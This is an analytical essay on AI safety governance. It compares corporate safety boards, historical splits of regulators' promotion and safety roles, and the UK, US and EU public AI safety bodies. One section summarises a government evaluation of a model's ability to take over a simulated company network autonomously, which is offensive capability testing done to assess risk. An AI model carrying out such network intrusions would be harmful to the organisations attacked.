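Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 can't outvote the founders, but they can sell, and a falling share price affects people inside the company. Each founder kept roughly 240 million shares after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so a fall of $10 a share would cost each of them about $2.4 billion on paper. Even if they plan to give away four-fifths of that money, each would lose about $480 million that they planned to keep. Employees with shares can also now see every day how a delay affects the share price.

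Because the trust controls a majority of board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's listing rules and doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, the board's chair and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. A separate board committee handles safety and risk. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Directors, unlike the trustees, can have a financial stake in Anthropic, and Financial Express reports a proposed $3 million share purchase by Liddell.

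Anthropic depends on its suppliers too. Its prospectus lists computing contracts worth $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, which it must pay "regardless of actual usage". A three-week delay wouldn't endanger the company, which had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But if the trust's directors stopped sales of a model for a year, Anthropic would lose that model's revenue and still owe the contract payments. Google and Amazon would have no general vote on the decision, but they could still put pressure on the directors, as Microsoft did without a vote after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

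After OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't. His answer was reassuring to them because they relied on the company and didn't want its chief executive suddenly removed, but it is less reassuring to anyone who hopes that Anthropic's trust could remove him in an emergency.

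## What happened when governments split promotion from safety

Boards and trusts leave responsibility for safety inside the organisation that builds the technology. Where a single government agency had to both promote an industry and keep it safe, governments have sometimes gone further and taken one of those jobs away from it, usually after a disaster.

### Why two advocates may learn more than one judge

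Courts don't ask one lawyer to represent both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason for this that also applies to government agencies.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to tighten, loosen or keep the safety rules for a type of reactor. An official can look for evidence that the reactor is dangerous, evidence that the rules are needlessly strict, or both. The government changes the rules if she finds only one kind, and keeps them if she finds both or neither. Her superiors can't see how hard she looked, so they can reward her only when her work leads to a change.

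Once she has found evidence of danger, she has a reason to stop looking, because evidence of safety would cancel it out and make it look as if she had found nothing.

In a simplified version of the model, each search costs her K and succeeds with probability x. If she searches on one side, her chance of changing the rules is x. If she searches on both, it is 2x(1 − x), the chance that exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds only x(1 − 2x), so she will do it only if her reward is at least

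K / [x(1 − 2x)].

Now suppose the government hires two officials and rewards one when it tightens the rules and the other when it loosens them. Each wins if her own search succeeds and her opponent's fails, which has a probability of x(1 − x). The reward she needs is smaller:

K / [x(1 − x)].

If a search costs $10,000 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, a single official needs a reward of $125,000 to do both searches and earns $60,000 on average. Each advocate needs a reward of about $42,000 and earns $10,000 on average, so the pair cost $20,000, a third as much as the single official. If searches succeed half the time or more, no reward of this kind will make the single official do both.

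This argument differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for dividing jobs, which depended on some tasks being harder to measure than others. Here both searches are equally hard to observe, and the problem is that their results cancel out.

The model has a drawback for anyone designing a regulator, because it assumes that a neutral government hears both advocates and then decides. Real safety regulators usually issue or refuse the licence themselves, so a body created to argue for safety is also the judge. Each advocate also has a reason to hide evidence that would help the other side, and the arrangement works only if the opponent can find it.

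### Four reforms

Carrigan's dissertation on American regulators, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), describes three of the best-known reforms. A fourth reform, in aviation, removed a duty from an agency without splitting the agency.

| | Conflict | Trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | The Atomic Energy Commission promoted reactors and also regulated them | Years of complaints that its safety rules were too lax | In 1974 Congress gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to another agency |
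| US aviation | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to promote flying and keep it safe | A ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people | In October 1996 Congress removed the duty to promote |
| US offshore oil | The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed, collected the revenue and regulated the drilling | The *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers | By October 2011 the Interior Department had given the three jobs to three bodies |
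| Japanese nuclear power | The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power | The Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011 | In 2012 Japan created a Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry |

### Nuclear power in the United States

The NRC opened in January 1975. In March 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and the reactor partly melted down. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with a similar valve 18 months earlier. They were lucky that their reactor was running at low power. No clear warning about the incident reached Three Mile Island.

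The presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, found signs that the old promotional outlook still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). This isn't surprising, since the NRC had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff. Changing the staff's views on which safety demands were reasonable would take longer than passing a law to change their mandate.

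No American power reactor has melted down since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but this good record began after the changes that followed the accident, not after the split. The NRC, which may deserve some of the credit, tightened its rules heavily. The industry had just seen how one company's mistake could hurt all the others, and it set up its own body to inspect plants.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

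The ValuJet aircraft caught fire because it was carrying oxygen generators that should not have been on board. Crash investigators also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that kind of cargo hold, even though they had urged it to do so years earlier.

Removing the FAA's duty to promote aviation did little by itself. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and didn't intend the FAA to change its organisation or functions. The FAA's head must still by law encourage the development of civil aeronautics, and Biber still listed the FAA among agencies with conflicting goals in 2009. The FAA's 1998 requirement for the fire equipment probably did more for passengers than the new wording.

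American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. But two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that the FAA had certified crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't know. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline crews would need. Because of this deception, the training material left MCAS out.

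The FAA depended on Boeing for staff as well as information. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, and Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. They acted for the regulator, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

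The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that taking all of the work back in-house would require roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The FAA would also have needed people who understood Boeing's newest designs as well as Boeing's engineers did, and the best place to learn about those designs was Boeing. An AI regulator would probably depend at least as heavily on developers for expertise.

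Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA relied on it throughout the safest years in the history of American airlines. The FAA also sometimes had the information it needed. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA left the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

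### The Minerals Management Service

The *Deepwater Horizon* disaster released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). The usual explanation for the disaster is that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated oil companies leniently because it also collected money from them. Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, called the agency's missions "distinct and conflicting" and announced within a month that he would divide them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) called the spill "entirely preventable" and said MMS deserved much of the criticism it received.

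Carrigan examined how MMS worked and found several problems with this explanation. Its revenue staff were based in Colorado, while the offshore staff who oversaw drilling in the Gulf worked from Louisiana. The two groups had separate managers and computer systems, and only a few senior officials were responsible for both. The offshore staff often failed to send the revenue staff the production figures they needed, which counts against the idea that they sacrificed safety to help collect revenue. Before the spill, reformers had wanted the two groups to work together more closely.

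Critics also objected that MMS paid for part of its offshore work with rent from oil companies. But Congress let it keep only some of the rent on leases that weren't yet producing oil. That rent ended when MMS let a company start production, so MMS had a slight reason to be strict. Congress also fixed the total in advance, so MMS had little to gain either way.

The worst recorded misconduct was in the revenue group, where investigators found in 2008 that nine employees had accepted gifts such as meals, trips and parties from oil companies. Carrigan's argument doesn't mean the safety inspectors were blameless, however. Some inspectors at the Lake Charles, Louisiana, office had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips until 2007. One employee there said that many inspectors had grown up in the same towns and worked on the same platforms as the people they inspected. Dividing MMS wouldn't have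 removed those ties between inspectors and the industry.

Carrigan's challenge is also weaker against a second conflict, inside the offshore group itself. The same division leased the seabed for drilling and regulated the drilling. Carrigan accepts that this made it easier for MMS to favour production, but he thinks the pressure to do so came from politicians and voters. In *Reform in Real Time*, he counted the congressional hearings at which MMS or its successors testified. Offshore regulation was a substantial topic at 22 of them from 1982 to 1995 and at only one from 1996 to 2009. Every relevant law Congress passed from 1995 to 2009 was mainly about increasing exploration or revenue.

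If this is right, a separate safety agency would have faced the same political pressure. It might have resisted it better because its staff would have had no leasing targets, but it would still have needed Congress to take an interest.

The spill revived that interest for a while. Hearings on regulation rose to 13 in 2010, then fell to seven in 2011 and three in 2012. By March 2011, polls showed that the public was more inclined to put economic growth ahead of the environment than it had been before the spill. Carrigan concluded that the break-up had little effect on how staff dealt with one another, because most of them had already worked separately.

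### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's former nuclear safety agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant.

Japan's government separated promotion from safety more carefully than Congress had in 1974. The law that created the new Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners, restricted its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. An official who expects to go back to the industry ministry in two years has a reason not to annoy her future managers. But many of the authority's first staff came from the old agency.

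In November 2024 the authority rejected an application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because of a possible active fault beneath it. This was the first refusal under the rules adopted after Fukushima. The owner had waited years for the decision and spent heavily on the plant.

But in 2023 Japan's parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the law that the authority administers to one that the industry ministry administers. The ministry can now approve operation beyond 60 years by not counting time that a reactor spent shut down, although the authority must still check that ageing reactors are safe. The authority's five commissioners approved its part in the change by four votes to one, with the geologist Akira Ishiwatari voting against.

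### What before-and-after comparisons can't show

Governments usually reorganise a regulator just after something has gone badly wrong, so even a reform that has no effect is likely to look successful. If an industry has a major accident once every 25 years on average, there is about a two-in-three chance that it will have none in the ten years after such a reform.

A disaster also changes more than how regulators are organised. After *Deepwater Horizon*, drilling companies had seen BP pay tens of billions of dollars. After Fukushima, Japan shut down its reactors, and none operated for almost two years from September 2013, so a spotless safety record in those years is weak evidence of how well they were regulated.

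The same difficulty applies to failures, so Three Mile Island doesn't prove that the 1974 split was a mistake. The NRC gave the reactor its operating licence in 1978, but the Atomic Energy Commission had approved its construction in 1969, and an undivided commission might have done worse. Comparing many agencies at the same time, some with one job and some with several, helps separate the effect of the structure from other factors.

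### A comparison of 144 agencies

Carrigan made such a comparison using scores from the White House budget office, which rated almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He used the part of each rating that measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether a programme had met its goals. He combined the scores for 1,062 programmes into one score for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets.

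| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 |
| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does something else | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies with both kinds of job scored about nine points lower than the rest. After Carrigan allowed for agencies' funding and political leanings, the gap was 9.5 points, or about 20 per cent of the average mixed agency's score. It was nearly the same when he compared agencies only with others in the same government department, so badly run departments alone don't explain it.

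Mixed agencies scored about the same on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on their others (48.2), which suggests that regulation did not always lose to the other job. Combining the two jobs seems to have hurt both about equally.

Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programmes did worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff in that position were less sure how their work related to the agency's goals. For example, an inspector who has to help a drilling company and may also have to stop its work can reasonably wonder which task she will be judged on.

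This evidence has weaknesses. Officials in George W. Bush's administration gave higher scores to agencies with more conservative leanings, and the difference was as large as the one Carrigan was studying, although he adjusted for it. The scores measured whether agencies met their goals, not how many accidents happened, so an agency could score well by meeting modest goals. Only 11 of the agencies did nothing but regulate. Congress may also tend to give several jobs to agencies whose work was already difficult, in which case splitting them would help less than the 20 per cent suggests.

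Still, this is better evidence for separation than any of the four reforms, because the agencies were not selected for comparison on the basis of having had a disaster.

### What separation and prioritising cost

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to combine leasing, regulation and revenue collection, which two agencies had previously shared. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) recounts that those agencies coordinated so badly that the government lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In 2010, the department began to separate the work again.

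People in some jobs have to share information even when their goals conflict. The staff who lease a piece of seabed learn about its geology, and the staff who approve a well there need the same knowledge. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, made a similar argument in 2010, when Congress was considering whether to take away the Fed's power to supervise banks. He said that setting interest rates made the Fed a better supervisor, and that supervising banks helped it as a central bank. He was defending his own institution's powers, but the argument's merits don't depend on his motive.

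An agency can instead keep both jobs and put one first. Carrigan and Poole warn that it will then neglect the other. The US Food and Drug Administration built its reputation on careful approval of new medicines and paid less attention to medicines already on sale. In Britain, the Financial Services Authority had to protect bank customers and stop banks taking excessive risks. Under pressure from politicians and the press, it concentrated on making banks treat customers fairly. Israel's banking supervisor had the same two jobs and faced similar pressure, but resisted it because it saw itself as a guardian of the banks' stability. Britain was more exposed than Israel when the financial crisis came.

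The British safety body had two jobs that both protected the public, and it neglected the one whose failures were harder to see until they were very large. A safety body can therefore lose focus even when everything it does is called safety. An AI safety institute could likewise spend its effort on harms that users complain about every day and leave too little for the rare and severe ones.

### Redirecting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

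Fifty years after the split, Congress decided that the NRC had become too focused on safety. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, required the agency to rewrite its mission statement. The NRC now has to license and regulate efficiently, in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. Its new statement, adopted in January 2025, includes "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

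President Trump went further with an executive order in May 2025. He told the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also ordered it to cut staff, rewrite its regulations and reconsider the assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. The order set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050.

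There is a serious argument for some of this, because a regulator with only one purpose is blamed for an accident but not for a reactor that nobody builds, even though people die from the pollution when a utility burns coal instead. The order noted that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. High costs and weak demand also held back construction, and reactor orders had begun to collapse before the NRC could have caused it. Still, in Dewatripont and Tirole's terms, the United States had made the NRC both the advocate for safety and the judge.

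Congress and the president could have addressed this by leaving the NRC to advocate for safety and having another body weigh the benefits. Instead, they gave the agency back part of the job of promoting nuclear power. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC doesn't build or fund reactors, but its staff again have to serve two goals that can conflict. It is far easier to measure whether they meet an 18-month deadline than how well they review safety, so a reviewer who is still unsure about a design in the seventeenth month has a clear reason to approve it.

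It is much too early to look for an effect on accidents, but the redirection does show that a separate body's purpose is not secure without continuing political support. Carrigan and Poole distinguish an agency's independence on paper from its independence in practice. The NRC had a good deal of independence on paper, since the law lets the president remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

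## Public bodies created for AI safety

President Trump could redirect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) even though it had a founding statute, commissioners with fixed terms and the power to license reactors. Most of the public bodies that governments have set up for AI since 2023 have none of these. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart can give advice, but they can test models only if developers let them. The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to models, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

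### Three bodies in late 2026

Britain founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It studies what advanced models can do, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. AISI is a directorate within a government department, so it has no legal existence of its own. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work.

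Mint's *AI oversight* calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, with about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The American body also dates from November 2023 and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's.

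The AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital department. The Commission created it in January 2024, and the European Union's AI Act then gave it the job of supervising general-purpose models. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for these models began on 2 August 2026.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute | No statute; a House committee has advanced a bill | A Commission decision and the AI Act |
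| Parent | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Money | About £66 million a year, plus the £120 million promised in October | $10 million a year | Paid from the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Very few, under an acting director | More than 125 in 2025, not all of them supervising developers |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can demand it |
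| Powers | Test, advise and publish | Test and advise | Demand information, test models, prepare orders and fines |

Anthropic spent an average of about $20 million a day on computing in 2025. The American centre's annual budget would have covered half a day of that spending, and AISI's would have covered less than five days. A tester needs much less computing power than a company that trains models, but it still needs enough to run long experiments, and it has to hire from the same small group of experts.

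### What each could do about an unfinished test

Suppose all three bodies hear in week two of the release example that the developer plans to launch without finishing its evaluation.

AISI could tell the developer why the test matters, offer to help and warn ministers. It could do little more, because it can't compel a company to cooperate or to act on a serious risk, as Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Ministers couldn't simply block the launch either, since Britain has no law on the safety of frontier models. The American centre would be in much the same position, although a call from the White House might have some influence.

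The EU's AI Office may not be able to stop a model before its release, because developers don't need its permission to release one. But the AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the Office can ask for documents and examine the models. If it finds a breach, the Commission can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is more.

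An investigation would take far longer than a week, so the law has to work mainly by deterrence. Suppose the developer has annual sales of €20 billion, so the largest possible fine is €600 million, and waiting would cost it €100 million. If it cares only about money, it will launch if it sees a 10 per cent chance of the full fine, an expected fine of €60 million, but wait if it sees a 20 per cent chance, an expected fine of €120 million. After four months of enforcement, developers have had little chance to learn which probability is closer to the truth.

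### AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. AISI published an evaluation of the model's hacking ability six days later.

AISI had access because Anthropic chose to give it. In February 2025 the company had signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government and said it would keep working with AISI to evaluate models. Such a memorandum isn't a binding contract, and Anthropic could have withdrawn without breaking any law.

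Anthropic supplied the model, Mythos Preview, and AISI supplied the tests. Some of the tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025.

AISI also gave Mythos Preview a simulated company network to take over. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

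Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had nobody defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. But even one success showed that a model could carry out the whole attack unaided, which mattered to anyone with a poorly defended network.

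AISI couldn't require Anthropic to act on these results, for example by insisting on more time, a stronger safeguard or a later release. It didn't need to, because Anthropic had already decided to hold the model back. The case therefore doesn't show what happens when a developer thinks a model is ready and AISI disagrees. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when public and company assessments differ.

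Voluntary testing can still lead to repairs. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. But the company had strong commercial reasons to fix them, so this case doesn't show whether it would have done the same if the repair had meant missing a launch.

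### How public bodies compare with internal teams

| | Internal safety team | British and American institutes | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Safety, inside a company that exists to build AI | Testing and research on risks, inside governments that want growth | Enforcing the AI Act and encouraging the use of AI |
| Timing and depth of access | From early in training, with colleagues to ask | Usually near release, and only what the developer agrees to show | Can demand documents and access, including source code |
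| Stop authority | Usually none of its own | None | The Commission can order a model restricted or withdrawn |
| Pay and recruitment | High salaries and shares | Government pay, sometimes with supplements | European civil service pay |
| Freedom to publish | The company decides | Depends on ministers and on agreements with developers | Must protect trade secrets |
| What can end or redirect it | A reorganisation by executives | A decision by ministers or the president, or developers withdrawing access | A change in the AI Act, or in how firmly the Commission enforces it |

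The main advantage of a separate body such as AISI is that its testers gain nothing from an early launch, unlike a safety researcher with OpenAI shares. But the testers answer to ministers, who want investment and jobs from the same companies AISI is testing.

Staff inside a developer have much better access than an outside body does, particularly while a model is in training. An outside body that saw only finished models would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack. The Commons committee lists weak controls on training and on the internal use of models among the ten gaps it found in Britain's arrangements.

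None of the three public bodies can halt a release before it happens, a power OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has on paper. But the Commission's powers over a released model are harder for a developer to escape, because its managers can change company policy but not the law.

Pay makes it hard for governments to recruit. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares. AISI has advertised senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000 (roughly $195,000). That is generous for the British civil service and attracts some people who want to work on safety for its own sake, but someone who could do either job would earn far less working for the state.

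AISI could publish a finding about Mythos Preview that Anthropic might have preferred to announce in its own words. Researchers at a developer usually need the company's approval before they publish. A public body doesn't need that approval, but it can publish freely only while its government wants it to.

Public bodies seem to last longer than safety teams inside companies. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after ten months, while AISI has existed for three years under three prime ministers, and its funding has grown. But a government can keep an institute and change its purpose, so an institute's survival doesn't show that safety is still its priority.

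### New names and narrower aims

Both governments changed their institutes' names and aims in 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. He told the institute to concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He presented the change as a way to protect citizens and help "unleash AI and grow the economy".

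Critics objected that people would still suffer from biased systems in areas such as hiring and policing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* had argued in 2024 that AISI should test AI more in particular settings, together with the regulators responsible for them. Kyle's change moved AISI further from that kind of work.

The narrower remit may have helped AISI address catastrophic risks. It no longer has to divide its effort between biased software and AI that helps people make bioweapons, so it is less likely to neglect rare, severe harms in the way Britain's financial regulator did. But people harmed by biased software need another body to take up that work, and renaming the institute did not create one.

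The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped the word "Safety" from the institute's name and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute had been created to find problems in the industry's products, and the renamed centre would still test for risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it also had to assess foreign AI systems and protect American companies from what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation.

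Lutnick could argue that American companies need a technical body they trust, and that they would share less with one that seemed to be looking for reasons to regulate them. The centre's critical 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was useful security work that also suited a department trying to sell American AI. It would be harder for such a department to publish a finding that an American model is unsafe.

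### AISI in a government that wants growth

Burnham's government moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister, in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* explains that the new centre of government would include an AI Taskforce to "unlock the opportunities" AI holds for growth, prosperity and public services. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the civil service's adoption of AI, so the department that tests AI through AISI is now also responsible for getting officials to use it.

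The same person can have duties to both safety and growth. Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser when the institute published its first report on trends in frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In September 2026 she became AISI's vice-chair, as recorded in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and also the security adviser to the AI Taskforce. This means someone from AISI is present when officials plan for growth, which is how Schlanger's civil rights office gained much of its influence. It could also make her more reluctant to raise objections that would disrupt those plans.

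In July Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that housed AISI. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that the government argued technology policy would work better alongside economic policy, while critics feared that AI safety would lose institutional focus. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. At the end of November AISI's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

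Ministers justify spending on AISI partly by its benefits to the economy. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents AI security as a source of investor confidence that will "help drive adoption across businesses and public services". This is a good reason to pay for testing as long as testing and growth support each other, but a much weaker reason to uphold a finding that would keep a popular model off the British market.

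There is little sign so far that the growth agenda has silenced AISI. On 30 November it published a letter to Burnham from its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

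That is a blunt warning from a government body. But Burnham had asked AISI to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and the warning supported his call for an international agreement. We would learn more about AISI's independence from a warning that ministers didn't want, such as one about a company about to announce a large investment in Britain.

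### The American centre stops publishing

The American centre had three leaders between April and July 2026. The Trump administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

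On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an unnamed White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI. Two former officials later told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the White House had asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices.

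Critics fear political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, because a centre with $10 million and an acting director has little to lose from a powerful sponsor but would find it hard to resist pressure from one.

The administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says the country is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised 30 September 2026) summarises the agency's work in this field as research, testing, standards and best practice, without mentioning safety. In September leading developers signed a voluntary safety pact with the White House, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether they keep to it.

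The centre's experience is strong evidence that having safety as its main purpose is not enough to keep a dedicated body focused on it. Within three years the government had changed the centre's name twice, given it duties towards the industry and apparently drawn its leaders towards the White House. None of this required an act of Congress, and it happened while accidents with AI agents were making the centre's original job more important.

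The AI Office has firmer legal protection, because the Commission can't change the AI Act without the European Parliament and the member states. But the Office resembles the agencies that governments split after disasters, since it both supervises developers and promotes AI. Carrigan's comparison suggests that a body with both jobs tends to do each a little worse.

### Working with developers' permission

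A tester that needs a developer's permission has to consider how its findings will affect its next request for access. Suppose a developer that cares only about money gains $6 million from cooperating with AISI, through free expert testing and a better reputation, but would lose $50 million from a damaging public finding. If the chance of such a finding is 10 per cent, the expected cost is $5 million and the developer cooperates. If AISI becomes more thorough and the chance rises to 15 per cent, the expected cost is $7.5 million and the developer withholds its next model.

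Refusing testing would also hurt a company, especially if its rivals had agreed to it and journalists noticed. That risk probably explains much of the cooperation AISI gets. It has less effect on the terms of access, because outsiders can see that a company has refused all access but not that it supplied a model four days before launch instead of four weeks.

Public bodies also depend on developers for staff. Leung led governance work at OpenAI before she joined AISI. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then became head of AI safety at the American institute, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Such people know how developers train their models and which questions to ask. But a tester who hopes to work for a developer later may test its models less strictly. A no-return rule like the one Japan has for its nuclear regulators would remove the temptation, but it would drive away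 many of the people governments need, who already accept lower pay.

OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new British AI biosecurity laboratory £200 million in credits for using their models, according to TVN24's Polish-language report *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*. The laboratory is meant to detect biological threats and is separate from AISI, so the credits don't directly compromise AISI's testing of either company's models, but they give the British government one more reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

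### Proposals for a statutory footing

Keir Starmer's government, which preceded Burnham's, said it would put AISI on a statutory footing and consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, as recorded in Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Britain still had neither in November 2026. That month, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but didn't require them to accept it.

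People who want a stronger AISI disagree about whether it should become a regulator. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed giving it authority to set and enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making it independent of ministers' daily control but not giving it regulatory powers, because developers and researchers might stop trusting it as a technical body if it could punish them.

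The Commons committee proposed a third arrangement in its November report. AISI would supply the evidence, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service that nobody can control. In the release example, it could order the developer to finish the three-week test.

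This plan separates finding evidence from judging it, in line with Dewatripont and Tirole's model. It would also let AISI's scientists keep working closely with developers without having to decide on penalties. But developers might share less with AISI once its results could lead to a ban, so the plan would need the legal right of access that the committee also wants. The regulator would also need its own experts, or it would depend on AISI much as the FAA depended on Boeing's engineers.

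A British law would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, and a developer that didn't want to lose those customers might delay the launch everywhere. But if the British market was too small to justify a delay, the company could launch elsewhere first.

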